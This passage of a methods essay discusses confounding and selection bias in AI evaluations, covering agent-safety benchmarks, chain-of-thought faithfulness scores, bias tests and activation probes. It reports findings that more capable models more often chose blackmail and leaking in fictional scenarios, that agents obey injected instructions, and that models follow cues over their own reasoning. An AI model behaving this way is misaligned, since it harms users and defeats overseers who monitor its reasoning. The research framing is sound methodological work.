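Ren and colleagues found that, across the chat models, accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) but at only 0.20 with the calibration measure. Using the calibration measure separates calibration from accuracy without comparing models at equal accuracy, so it doesn't create collider bias.

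### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a capability adjustment to benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. (A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, covered only five models.)

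Their capability score averaged two standardised test scores, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. They compared the benchmarks with three separately measured outcomes: success on 40 multi-turn retail tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with task success and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking, so more capable models were better at their jobs and, in this sample, more likely to misbehave. The negative correlation is less certain because it shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models in July 2026, though the data are also consistent with no change.

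Because the signs are opposite, the same adjustment can push estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a safety score has a correlation of 0.5 with capability. Adjusting for capability subtracts 0.30 from the numerator of the score's partial correlation with task success, but adds 0.22 to the numerator of its partial correlation with avoiding misaligned actions. Adjustment can therefore make a safety benchmark look better, so it isn't always the cautious choice.

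The next table shows the correlation between each safety score and each outcome after adjusting for capability. The 95% intervals come from resampling the organisations that developed the models.

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
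| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

Eight of the nine intervals include zero, and most also include correlations large enough to matter. Wang and colleagues estimate that with about 18 models they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more. They detected no association between the safety scores and task success beyond what capability explains, and they rightly say this doesn't show there is none.

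The exception is AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak resistance. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the correlation as evidence that the two tests agree, which is a weaker claim than that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Capability had a correlation of only +0.08 with jailbreak resistance in this sample, so its role in the graph probably matters less here than for the other outcomes.

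The R-Judge row uses the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless. With balanced accuracy, which gives harmless and dangerous records equal weight, the +0.37 falls to +0.04. Balanced accuracy also correlated with MMLU at +0.71, compared with +0.16 for the measure in the table. Across these models, those that were better at recognising danger also tended to have more general knowledge. We would expect this if danger recognition were a skill that both raises capability scores and makes models safer. But it doesn't show that safety training improves the skill or that the skill changes behaviour.

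The adjusted correlations in the audit measure whether a safety score helps predict an outcome once MMLU and GPQA scores are known. Adjusting for capability is reasonable for that purpose, regardless of which variables cause which. The correlations should not be read as the effect of safety training at equal capability, because a safety score is not a treatment and nobody can intervene on a benchmark result directly.

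### When inability looks like safety

AgentHarm scores a model by how much of each harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks. It produced valid output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent items, so it may have been too poor at using tools to do much harm. But inability can't explain the whole ranking, because Mistral-Nemo was about as weak on GPQA and had one of the worst AgentHarm scores.

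Suppose a model attempts 90% of harmful tasks and completes 30% of those it attempts. It completes 27% of all the tasks, so its safety score is 0.73. New training makes it less willing to do harm but much more capable, so it attempts 50% and completes 90% of those. It now completes 45% of all the tasks, and its score falls to 0.55.

The fall is real, because the new version would do more harm if criminals used it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 does better on most tests but may be less safe, because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. Yet the score in our example doesn't show that the training made the model less willing to help criminals, which the developer would also want to know.

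Adjusting for MMLU is a poor way to tell whether a model refused a task or failed at it. MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can know a lot of chemistry and still be bad at operating a web browser. Recording refusals, attempts and completions separately is better. AgentHarm's software already flags refusals, but the flag doesn't affect the score that Wang and colleagues analysed.

### Better comparisons

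Suppose a developer has three base models and gives safety training only to the largest. The training adds 10 points to that model's capability score, and the other two models keep their base scores.

| Model | Safety training | Base score | Final score | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Medium | No | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Large | Yes | 50 | 60 | 75% |

In the raw comparison, 75% against an average of 45%, the estimated effect of training is 30 points. This is too high if larger models behave more safely anyway. In the two untrained models, safe behaviour rises by one point for each extra point of capability. The predicted rate for an untrained model with the final score of 60 is therefore 70%, so adjusting for the final score reduces the estimated effect to only 5 points. The predicted rate at the base score of 50 is 60%, so adjusting for the base score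 gives an estimate of 15 points.

The base score is the better control because safety training can't have changed it. But the 15-point estimate still depends on the pattern in the smaller models continuing up to a score of 50, where the developer hasn't tested a model without safety training. The developer can check this by testing the large model without safety training. If it behaves safely 60% of the time, the training's total effect on that model is 15 points, and no regression is needed.

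The strongest design compares two versions of one base model, with and without safety training, because they have the same architecture, pretraining data and compute. A raw base model may follow instructions so badly that it fails at harmful tasks and looks safe, so the developer should give both versions the ordinary training in following instructions and using tools, and add safety training to only one. Repeating this with several base models and several training runs would show how much the effect of safety training varies.

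Ren and colleagues doubt that the field can rely on comparisons that hold the model constant. Researchers have often agreed to evaluate safety methods this way, but later work has ignored the agreement because bigger models score better. That is a good reason to design public benchmarks that don't reward capability, but the comparison is just as valid for a developer who carries it out.

Outside researchers usually can't retrain a company's models, so they have to adjust for variables fixed before treatment. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, recommends adjusting only for pre-treatment variables that cause the treatment, the outcome or both. Base-model capability and pretraining compute are plausible candidates. Adjusting for either is unlikely to do much harm through M-bias, which Ding and Miratrix found to be small compared with ordinary confounding in most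 linear cases.

When a developer hasn't published a model's training compute, researchers can often estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Ren and colleagues had compute figures or estimates for 21 of their 26 chat models. Among base models, compute had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the capability score, so it was a good substitute for the score. It will be a worse substitute in a sample that spans several years if newer methods get more capability from the same compute.

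A base model's score is a pre-treatment variable only if the safety work starts after pretraining. If a developer removes documents about weapons from the pretraining data, the removal can lower the base model's score, which makes the score an effect of the treatment. Compute would still be a suitable control if the developer fixed it before choosing the data.

Capability is also unlikely to be the only confounder. After adjusting for it, Wang and colleagues still found large differences in safety between organisations. Among the more capable models, the score for avoiding blackmail and leaking ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. Besides safety training, an organisation chooses its data, its instruction training and the products its models are for, and these may also affect behaviour. Comparing models from the same organisation removes some of these differences, although most organisations in the audit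 had only a few models.

Whatever they adjust for, researchers should report the total effect beside the adjusted one. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so a company could say that its new model is no more sycophantic than others of the same capability. That might be true and useful to researchers looking for better training methods, but if the company's training made the model both more capable and more sycophantic, users will encounter the full increase in sycophancy. In the partial correlation example, the group should report both 0.50 and 0.04, give the interval for each, and say which graph would make each one the answer to their question.

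## Restricting the analysis to correct or answered items

A capability threshold filters out whole models, but evaluators also filter individual answers, for example by keeping only the correct ones. A wrong answer may come from a misread question or a slip in arithmetic, so it can seem to reveal little about how the model normally works. On some tests the model can decline to answer, which leaves nothing to classify.

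Keeping only correct answers adjusts for correctness, which is a post-treatment variable. If new training changes which questions a model gets right, it also changes which answers stay in the analysis.

### Correctness as a collider

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. The reasoning is *faithful* if it actually produces the answer. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need it to be faithful.

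Suppose a model relies on its written reasoning for half of all questions. Independently, it has a shortcut for half of them, such as a memorised answer. Either one is enough for a correct answer, and with neither the model is wrong:

relies on written reasoning → correct answer ← has a shortcut

Out of 400 questions, the results would be as follows.

| | Has a shortcut | Has no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
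| Relies on its reasoning | 100 correct | 100 correct |
| Doesn't rely on it | 100 correct | 100 wrong |

The model relies on its reasoning for 200 of the 400 questions, or 50%. The filter removes the 100 wrong answers, none of which relied on reasoning, so the rate among correct answers is 200 of 300, or 67%. The rate is 100% among correct answers without a shortcut and 50% among those with one. Reliance and shortcuts are independent across all 400 questions, but filtering makes them negatively associated among the correct answers.

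Suppose that new training removes every shortcut, but the model still relies on its written reasoning for half of all questions. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. All the correct answers now come from written reasoning, so reliance among correct answers rises from 67% to 100%. A developer who looked only at those answers would wrongly conclude that the training had made the reasoning more faithful.

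### The selection gap

Let *A* be 1 when the model relies on its reasoning and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 when the answer is correct. The rate of reliance among correct answers is E[*AC*] / P(*C* = 1). Subtracting the rate among all answers gives the error that the filter introduces:

gap = E[*AC*] / P(*C* = 1) − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*] · P(*C* = 1)) / P(*C* = 1) = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

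Cov is the covariance, which is positive when reliance and correctness tend to occur together. In the example, E[*AC*] is 0.5, because the model is always correct when it relies on its reasoning. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125, and the gap is 0.125 / 0.75, or about 17 percentage points.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive this formula and point out that it needs no causal assumptions. It is algebraic, so it holds for any yes-or-no score and any filter. The gap equals the error rate multiplied by the difference in *A* between correct and wrong answers, here 0.25 × (0.67 − 0), so it can never exceed the error rate. If a model gets 98% of questions right, dropping the wrong answers can move the score by at most 2 percentage points.

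A filter can also reverse the order of two models. In a simulated example from Pan and Pan, model A relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and model B 70%, but among correct answers the figures are 50% and 31%. The example assumes that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Model B almost never has a shortcut, so it reached most of its few correct answers without relying on its reasoning. Pan and Pan then varied model A's reliance and shortcuts over a grid of values. The order reversed in 40.6% of cases under the same assumption, but in fewer than 0.01% when reasoning without a shortcut succeeded 10% of the time.

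### Measuring the gap on arithmetic problems

To measure the gap, an evaluator needs a faithfulness score for wrong answers as well as correct ones. Pan and Pan got one by writing arithmetic problems in which each step uses the results of earlier steps, so a program can compute the right answer even after someone changes an intermediate value. Each model solved the original problem and, in a separate prompt, a version with one value changed. Pan and Pan called the model *compliant* if its answer to the changed version matched the program's.

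| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliant, all answers | Compliant, correct answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (+4.3 to +10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (+0.2 to +11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to +6.6) |

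For GLM-5.3, the main model in the study, 299 of the 1,000 problems were both correct and compliant. The formula gives (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 ≈ 0.074, which is the 7.4 points in the table. The intervals for the last two models include zero, but those runs were small.

The result clearly shows that the filter raises this score, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a model has to solve the changed problem to count as compliant. A model that relied entirely on its reasoning but often made arithmetic errors would get a low score. The two versions of a problem also share most of their steps, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the other, whether or not its reasoning is faithful.

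Pan and Pan's causal model has seven variables: the problem's difficulty, whether the model has a shortcut, whether it relies on its reasoning, whether that reasoning is correct, whether the answer is correct, whether the experimenter changed a value, and whether the model complied. It allows a gap to arise through the collider, as in the 400 questions, or through difficulty:

correct answer ← difficulty → compliance

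In the second case, the score can rise without any shortcut. Correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems, so keeping only correct answers increases the share of easy problems in the sample. If models also comply more often on easy problems, this raises the score.

To see how much the mix might matter, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by *D*, the number of operations that an experimenter could edit, and split the covariance exactly:

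Cov(*A*, *C*) = Cov(E[*A* | *D*], E[*C* | *D*]) + E[Cov(*A*, *C* | *D*)]

Here *A* stands for compliance. The first term is large when groups with high accuracy also have high compliance. For GLM-5.3 it accounted for 42.8% of the gap (interval 26.8% to 69.1%), or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The rest of the gap arises among problems with the same number of operations, and its cause is unknown.

The number of operations is a rough measure of difficulty, so the 42.8% isn't the share that difficulty causes. GLM-5.3 complied on 92% of problems with one operation, 38% of those with three and 55% of those with eleven. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%.

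### Were there any shortcuts?

The arithmetic problems also contained a suggested answer, which was right about 70% of the time, so a model could have copied it instead of calculating. Pan and Pan's detector found no copying in the main runs. But it flagged an answer only if it matched the suggestion and was either wrong or came with reasoning that mentioned the suggestion. It would have missed a model that copied a correct suggestion without mentioning it. It is therefore unclear from the main runs whether the collider produced any of the gap.

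They do show that the rules in the 400-question example are too simple for these models. If there were no shortcuts and every correct answer came from faithful reasoning, all correct answers would be compliant, and the gap for GLM-5.3 would be about 48 points.

In a small separate test, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a value stated in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a wrong value on all 12 problems where this could be detected, and answered each one incorrectly. An evaluator who kept only correct answers would have discarded all 12 cases, though they are the clearest evidence that the model will follow a cue over its own calculation.

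For ordinary questions, a program can seldom compute the right response to an edit, so researchers may have to ask people whether the reasoning looks faithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed a set of these judgments and found that 69% of the reasoning marked unfaithful led to a wrong answer. Keeping only the correct answers would discard most of the unfaithful reasoning that a detector is supposed to find.

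Restricting the analysis to correct answers would also make detectors of unfaithfulness look better. Angdembay and colleagues measured the probability that each of several detectors ranks an unfaithful example above a faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Detectors based on simple measures of the model's behaviour scored 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers but no better than chance on wrong ones. A language model acting as judge scored 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

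### What earlier studies filtered on

Pan and Pan also examined 18 papers on faithfulness and related evaluations to see which answers each analysis used. Some papers filter answers in one analysis but not in another. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searches for illogical steps only in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, but its comparison of paired questions uses every retained pair.

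Other papers filter on criteria other than correctness. Martin Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, even if that answer was wrong. Yanda Chen and colleagues kept cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The gap formula also applies to these filters, with *C* standing for the criterion that decides which cases are kept. Pan and Pan didn't draw a systematic sample of papers, so their review can't show how common each filter is.

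Accuracy can distort a faithfulness score even when no items are filtered out. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed a score that counts a model as unfaithful when it gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, since it apparently didn't need the reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović applied this score to three families of models on multiple-choice questions in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). Some small models scored as very unfaithful, largely because they favored certain answer letters regardless of the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the score by how often a model chose the same letter after the options were shuffled.

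Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score but 74% of the variation in the corrected one, on which more accurate models scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may already have the information in the written steps and so reach the same answer without them. They didn't test this explanation, but they reasonably conclude that a change in the answer is a poor measure of faithfulness.

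Keeping only correct answers raised compliance on the arithmetic problems, but it would lower this faithfulness score if accuracy and agreement are also associated across the questions put to a single model. So an evaluator can't assume that a figure based only on correct answers is too high. Adjusting the score for accuracy wouldn't solve the problem either, because relying on reasoning may make a model more accurate, just as safety training may raise its capability score.

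### A bias test with fewer answers

Some tests of social bias count only the questions that the model answered. KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark, includes ambiguous questions that ask which of two people did something without giving enough information to tell. The correct response is "unknown". If the model names someone anyway, its answer either fits a stereotype or goes against it. A common measure of bias is the share of these answers that fit the stereotype.

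In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, the study that also assigned response lengths, Han gave the style-trained model further safety training and tested both versions on 8,139 ambiguous questions.

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 1,397 | 535 |
| Counter-stereotyped answers | 223 | 40 |
| "Unknown" | 6,519 | 7,416 |
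| Unreadable responses | 0 | 148 |
| Stereotyped share of answers | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| Stereotyped share of all questions | 17.2% | 6.6% |

The training changed 827 of the 1,397 stereotyped answers to "unknown", and only 11 "unknown" responses to stereotyped answers. Someone using the trained model would see far fewer stereotypes. Yet the stereotyped share of answers other than "unknown" rose by almost 7 points, so the model had become more biased by the common measure.

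The share rose because the training cut its denominator from 1,620 answers to 575 and removed counter-stereotyped answers at a higher rate than stereotyped ones. Of the stereotyped answers, 37% were unchanged, compared with 13% of the counter-stereotyped ones. The training affects whether the model answers, so the two shares describe different sets of questions.

Excluding the unreadable responses restricts the analysis in the same way, but to a lesser degree. Han recovered the wording and found that 42 of the 148 responses had chosen a person, 34 of them in line with the stereotype. Counting these 42 would lower the share only to 92.2%.

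Han separates how often the model answers from what it says when it does. The stereotyped rate among all questions is the answer rate multiplied by the stereotyped share of answers, so any change in it splits exactly into two parts:

change in stereotyped rate = old share × change in answer rate + new answer rate × change in share

For the two versions in the table, with unreadable responses counted as unanswered, the first part is 0.862 × (−12.8) = −11.1 points and the second is 0.071 × 6.8 = +0.5 points. The stereotyped rate fell by 10.6 points in total because the model answered less often.

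Han made seventeen such comparisons between the original model and versions with different training. The answer-rate part ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the other part never exceeded half a point. The training may still have changed the model's preferences, because each version answered a different set of questions, and when a model answers only 7% of the questions, even a large change in the share adds little to the total.

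### When the restriction is sound

Looking only at correct answers is fine if the question is about correct answers. The Putnam analysis measures how often a model reaches a right answer by illogical steps, and a wrong answer can't be an example of that. Similarly, if a coding product shows users only the programs that pass its tests, the company can compare how readable the passing programs are under two versions of the model, because users see no others. But if readability improves, it may only be because the new version passes a different set of tasks, not because it writes more readable code on any given task.

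A filter is also sound if it uses correctness recorded before the treatment. A developer could select the questions that the original model answered correctly, then compare the original and newly trained versions on all of them. The new training can't have changed which questions were selected, though the result applies only to that kind of question.

The developer should collect fresh answers from the original model for this comparison. If its answers vary from run to run, some questions are on the list because it happened to get them right once. Reusing those answers would guarantee the original model an accuracy of 100%, so the new version would seem worse even if the training had no effect.

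An evaluator who can score every answer usually doesn't need to filter them. Pan and Pan recommend using all the answers, though they admit that compliance is hard to interpret when the model got the original problem wrong. Such a model may match the program on the changed problem because its reasoning is partly faithful, or by coincidence.

### Items correct under both conditions

Sometimes the outcome exists only for answers that pass the filter. Medical researchers have this problem when a treatment affects who survives. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) gives the example of quality of life, which is defined only while a patient is alive. A treatment that saves very sick patients can lower the average quality of life among survivors without making anyone's life worse.

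A common solution is to compare treatments only among the patients who would survive under either one. In a comparison of two versions of a model, the equivalent group is the questions that both versions answer correctly. The other three groups are the questions that only the old version gets right, those that only the new version gets right, and those that neither gets right. A question's group doesn't depend on which version the evaluator runs on it, so the group can serve as a pre-treatment characteristic. *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (2018) makes the same argument about patients whose disease would or would not relapse under each treatment.

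Doctors can't normally tell which group a patient is in. A patient receives only one treatment, so one of the two outcomes that define the group is missing, as *Bayesian Inference for Sequential Treatments under Latent Sequential Ignorability* (2016) notes. But an evaluator can give the same question to both versions of a model. If decoding is deterministic, meaning the same prompt always produces the same output, running each version once shows which group the question is in.

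Han's counts illustrate this with answered questions instead of correct ones. Both versions of the model gave a readable answer to 564 of the ambiguous questions. On these questions, 527 answers (93.4%) were stereotyped before the safety training and 524 (92.9%) after it. The share hardly changed, so the rise of almost 7 points came from the change in which questions the model answered.

This comparison leaves out the main benefit of the training, that the model stopped guessing on 995 other questions. An evaluator should therefore either report the answer rate too or give the missing outcomes a value chosen in advance, as medical researchers sometimes do for patients who die. Calculating the stereotyped rate among all questions does the latter, because it counts "unknown" as not stereotyped.

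Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable next word, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Pan and Pan sometimes got different responses to the same prompt at that setting. When Han repeated one test in the same session, the stereotyped rate changed by only 0.013 points. Some questions may therefore be in the wrong group, but probably too few to matter here.

### When sampling hides the group

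At higher temperatures a model picks its words partly at random, so a question may be in one group on one run and another on the next. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the new version 80%. If the same randomness affected both versions, they could both be correct anywhere from 40% to 60% of the time. Separate runs would give 48%, but only because their randomness is independent. More runs would make the 60% and 80% estimates more precise, but wouldn't show how often both versions would be correct if they shared the same randomness.

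An evaluator can couple the two versions' sampling by giving them the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) does this to compare models. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the random numbers from an earlier run to work out what the model would have written if something had been different. There are many rules for turning random numbers into words. Switching from one to another can leave each word's probability unchanged but change how the outputs are paired, so the groups depend partly on which rule the evaluator assumes.

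She can avoid this by grouping questions by success rate, which doesn't depend on the luck of a single run. For example, she might keep the questions that each version answers correctly at least nine times in ten. If she then has to drop the remaining wrong answers, the gap formula limits the error to 10 points for each version, and it will usually be much smaller.

### Bounds from one-sided data

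In a live product, each question usually goes to only one version of the model. Suppose a company assigns questions at random to an old version, which answers 60% correctly, and a new version, which answers 80% correctly. Users find 50% of the old version's correct answers clear, and 60% of the new version's. The company wants to know whether the training made answers clearer on questions that both versions get right.

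The analysis could assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the training never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The new version would then get right every question that the old version gets right, so the questions both get right would make up 60% of all questions. They would be 60 / 80, or three quarters, of the questions the new version gets right.

Out of 100 questions, the new version answers 80 correctly, and 48 of those answers are clear. The group accounts for 60 of the 80, but we don't know which 60. If the other 20 are all clear, then 28 of the group's 60 answers are clear, or 47%. If none of the other 20 are clear, then 48 of the group's 60 are, or 80%. In the old version, 50% of the group's answers are clear, so the training changed the group's clarity by somewhere between −3 and +30 points. The simple comparison of correct answers gives +10, but the data don't show whether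 clarity in the group rose or fell.

Economists call these *Lee bounds*, after David Lee, who proposed them in 2009. For outcomes on a scale, such as a rating from 1 to 10, the method drops the highest or lowest values until the right share of answers remains, as *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) explains. The bounds cover only the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited questions, so an interval that also accounts for sampling error would be wider.

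Monotonicity is a strong assumption for language models, because new training often makes some answers wrong while it corrects others. Without this assumption, the group could be as small as 40% of the questions, and the bounds in the example widen to between −55 and +75 points. If an analyst wrongly assumes monotonicity, the bounds can exclude the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the treatment has no effect on the group, but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46.

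The company can check the monotonicity assumption by running both versions on a sample of its questions. In Han's study, the safety training mostly removed answers, so monotonicity would mean that it never added any. It added answers to 11 questions, while both versions answered 564. The assumption was therefore slightly wrong, and bounds that relied on it would have needed a small allowance for those 11 questions.

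A company may still have to choose a version when it has only bounds. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) looks for the treatment policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to an existing policy, while requiring that at least as many patients survive as under the existing one. A company could require the new version to get at least as many questions right as the old one, then choose between them based on the worst case for clarity.

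## Controls in the analysis of activations

Researchers also adjust for length and correctness when they study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is false, from activations. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. *Steering* means adding a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model generates text. *Ablation* means removing a direction or switching off a component such as a head.

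Steering and ablation are treatments because someone intervenes on the activations, whereas a probe's accuracy is only an association. Which variables an analyst should adjust for depends partly on when the model computed the activation.

### When an activation takes its value

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and then produces its response one token at a time:

prompt → activation before the response → response length and correctness

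When an analyst reads the activation at the end of the prompt, the prompt's length and wording may be confounders because they come before the activation. The response's length and correctness come after it, so adjusting for them can remove part of the activation's effect or create a spurious association.

| Where the activation is read | Already settled | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Prompt length and wording | Response length, correctness |
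| End of the response | All of the above | The judge's score |
| Average over the response | Prompt length and wording | Response length is partly a cause and partly an effect |

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that a few components dominate activations averaged over a response, and that the largest of them tracks response length. An analyst can't tell from such an average whether adjusting for length would remove nuisance variation or part of the effect being studied. This is because each activation helps determine the next token, including whether the response stops, and each new token affects later activations.

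Results also depend on when researchers read the activations. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked for a direction associated with one aspect of empathy in three models. The direction estimated before the response had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 to 0.20 with the one estimated from activations averaged over the response (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

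Prompt length is easier to control. *Rift* (2026) looks for a sign of deception in how many independent directions the activations span, which also depends on the number of tokens. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so *Rift* padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens. Padding raised the measure for honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies, and the lie prompt scored higher for all 20 facts tested. Prompt length therefore doesn't explain the remaining difference. But only the lie prompts contained role-play instructions, so the measure may be detecting role play rather than deception.

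### Attention heads that seemed to track length

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. The method prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and requests either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. A response is unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. The method scores each head by how strongly it contributes to the model's internal state, separately for unfair and fair responses. The supposed bias heads are those that rank near the top for unfair responses but not for fair ones.

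Picking a group takes fewer words than declining to pick one. When Alam reproduced the method with 60 questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's unfair responses averaged 35 tokens and its fair ones 105. So Alam used the same scores to make a second map of the heads, comparing short responses with long ones regardless of fairness. The bias and length maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, nine of the top ten bias heads were among the ten whose scores fell most in long responses. Four further checks also pointed to length.

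All of this evidence came from data in which unfair responses were nearly always short. To separate unfairness from length, Alam asked Qwen the same questions under two more prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence. These produced the long unfair responses and short fair ones that the original data lacked. Alam then correlated the score of the same ten supposed bias heads with length and with the unfair label under each prompt.

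| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.690 |

(One table in the paper gives +0.725 for the last figure.)

With all four prompts pooled, the score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. But the prompt came before both the activations and the response, so it can confound the two:

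head score ← prompt → response length

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this confounding, as comparing prompts of equal difficulty did in the router example. Within the short-sentence condition, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score.

Those responses averaged 10 tokens and varied little, so the 1% alone would be weak evidence about long responses. The change of sign between prompts and the order of the prompts by score are more convincing. After adjustment for length and label, the score was high for the short sentences and for the step-by-step responses, which averaged about 384 tokens, but low for the detailed explanations, which averaged about 165. A score that rose or fell with length would have put the detailed explanations in the middle.

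The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance across all responses, compared with 52% for length and the label together. The prompts differed in wording, instruction position and requested format, so Alam can't say which of these mattered.

### Why the heads may still not track bias

Ruling out length doesn't show that the heads track bias, because the unfair label was almost the same variable as whether the response named a social group. Alam's figures for the 60 short-sentence responses imply these counts:

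| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi correlation, which measures association between yes-or-no variables, was 0.95 between being labelled unfair and naming a group. No response was labelled unfair without naming a group, because the labelling rule requires a group's name. Almost no fair responses named one, because ten-token refusals tend to use wording like "not determined by gender" and leave the groups out. Alam measured this only for the short responses, and longer refusals may name groups more often.

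The heads might respond to bias, or only to words such as "men" and "women". A regression cannot separate two variables that differ in only one response. Length and whether a response named a group explained 53.4% of the variance in the score, length and the label explained 55.0%, and all three explained 55.8%.

Adjusting the original analysis for length wouldn't have helped either because, as Alam points out, it would have removed the contrast between fair and unfair responses. The solution is to collect different data, for example by fixing the candidate answers in advance and measuring the probability the model gives to each. A researcher could also ask the model to name both groups in every answer, whether or not it picks one.

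Ablation provides a separate test, because switching off heads that cause unfair answers should make those answers rarer. Ablation did not make them rarer in any of Alam's usable runs. One run on Llama appeared to lower the unfairness rate by 12.7 points, but 31% of its responses were too garbled or unclear to classify. The rate counts only classifiable responses, so the ablation had changed which responses were counted, and Alam excluded the run.

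The experiment could detect an effect when there was one. When Alam switched off heads chosen the opposite way, for scoring highly on fair responses but not unfair ones, 8 refusals on Qwen and 13 on Llama turned into picks, and no picks turned into refusals.

### An ablation that shortened the answers

Jisun's study shows how hard it is to interpret a length adjustment when the treatment is an edit to activations. In Gemma-2-9b, Jisun found a direction associated with *recognition*, here meaning showing an understanding of what someone else is going through. Jisun removed this direction at every layer and token while the model answered 50 prompts, then compared the answers with those the model wrote with random directions removed.

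GPT-4o rated the answers for understanding (cognitive empathy) and warmth (affective empathy), each on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate classifier, trained on labelled Reddit replies, scored understanding from 0 to 2. The ablation lowered all three scores, but it also shortened the average answer from 100 words to 66.

| Regression includes | Judge, understanding | Judge, warmth | Classifier, understanding |
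|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation only | −0.404 | −0.240 | −0.199 |
| Ablation and length | −0.173 | −0.073 | −0.292 |
| Ablation, length and prompt | −0.133 | −0.003 | −0.193 |

The top row estimates the total effect. Including the prompt is harmless, but length is a post-treatment variable.

The judge gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so 34 fewer words account for about 0.23 of the 0.404 drop in its score for understanding. When the regression also includes the prompt, the drop is no longer statistically significant (interval −0.35 to +0.08). If the ablation made the model write less about the person's situation, length is a proxy for content, as it was for thoroughness, and the adjustment removes a real loss of empathy from the estimate. Alternatively, the judge may give long answers higher scores whatever their content. Jisun describes the judge's drop as largely length-mediated,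 but the regression supports that only if nothing unmeasured affects both the length and the score.

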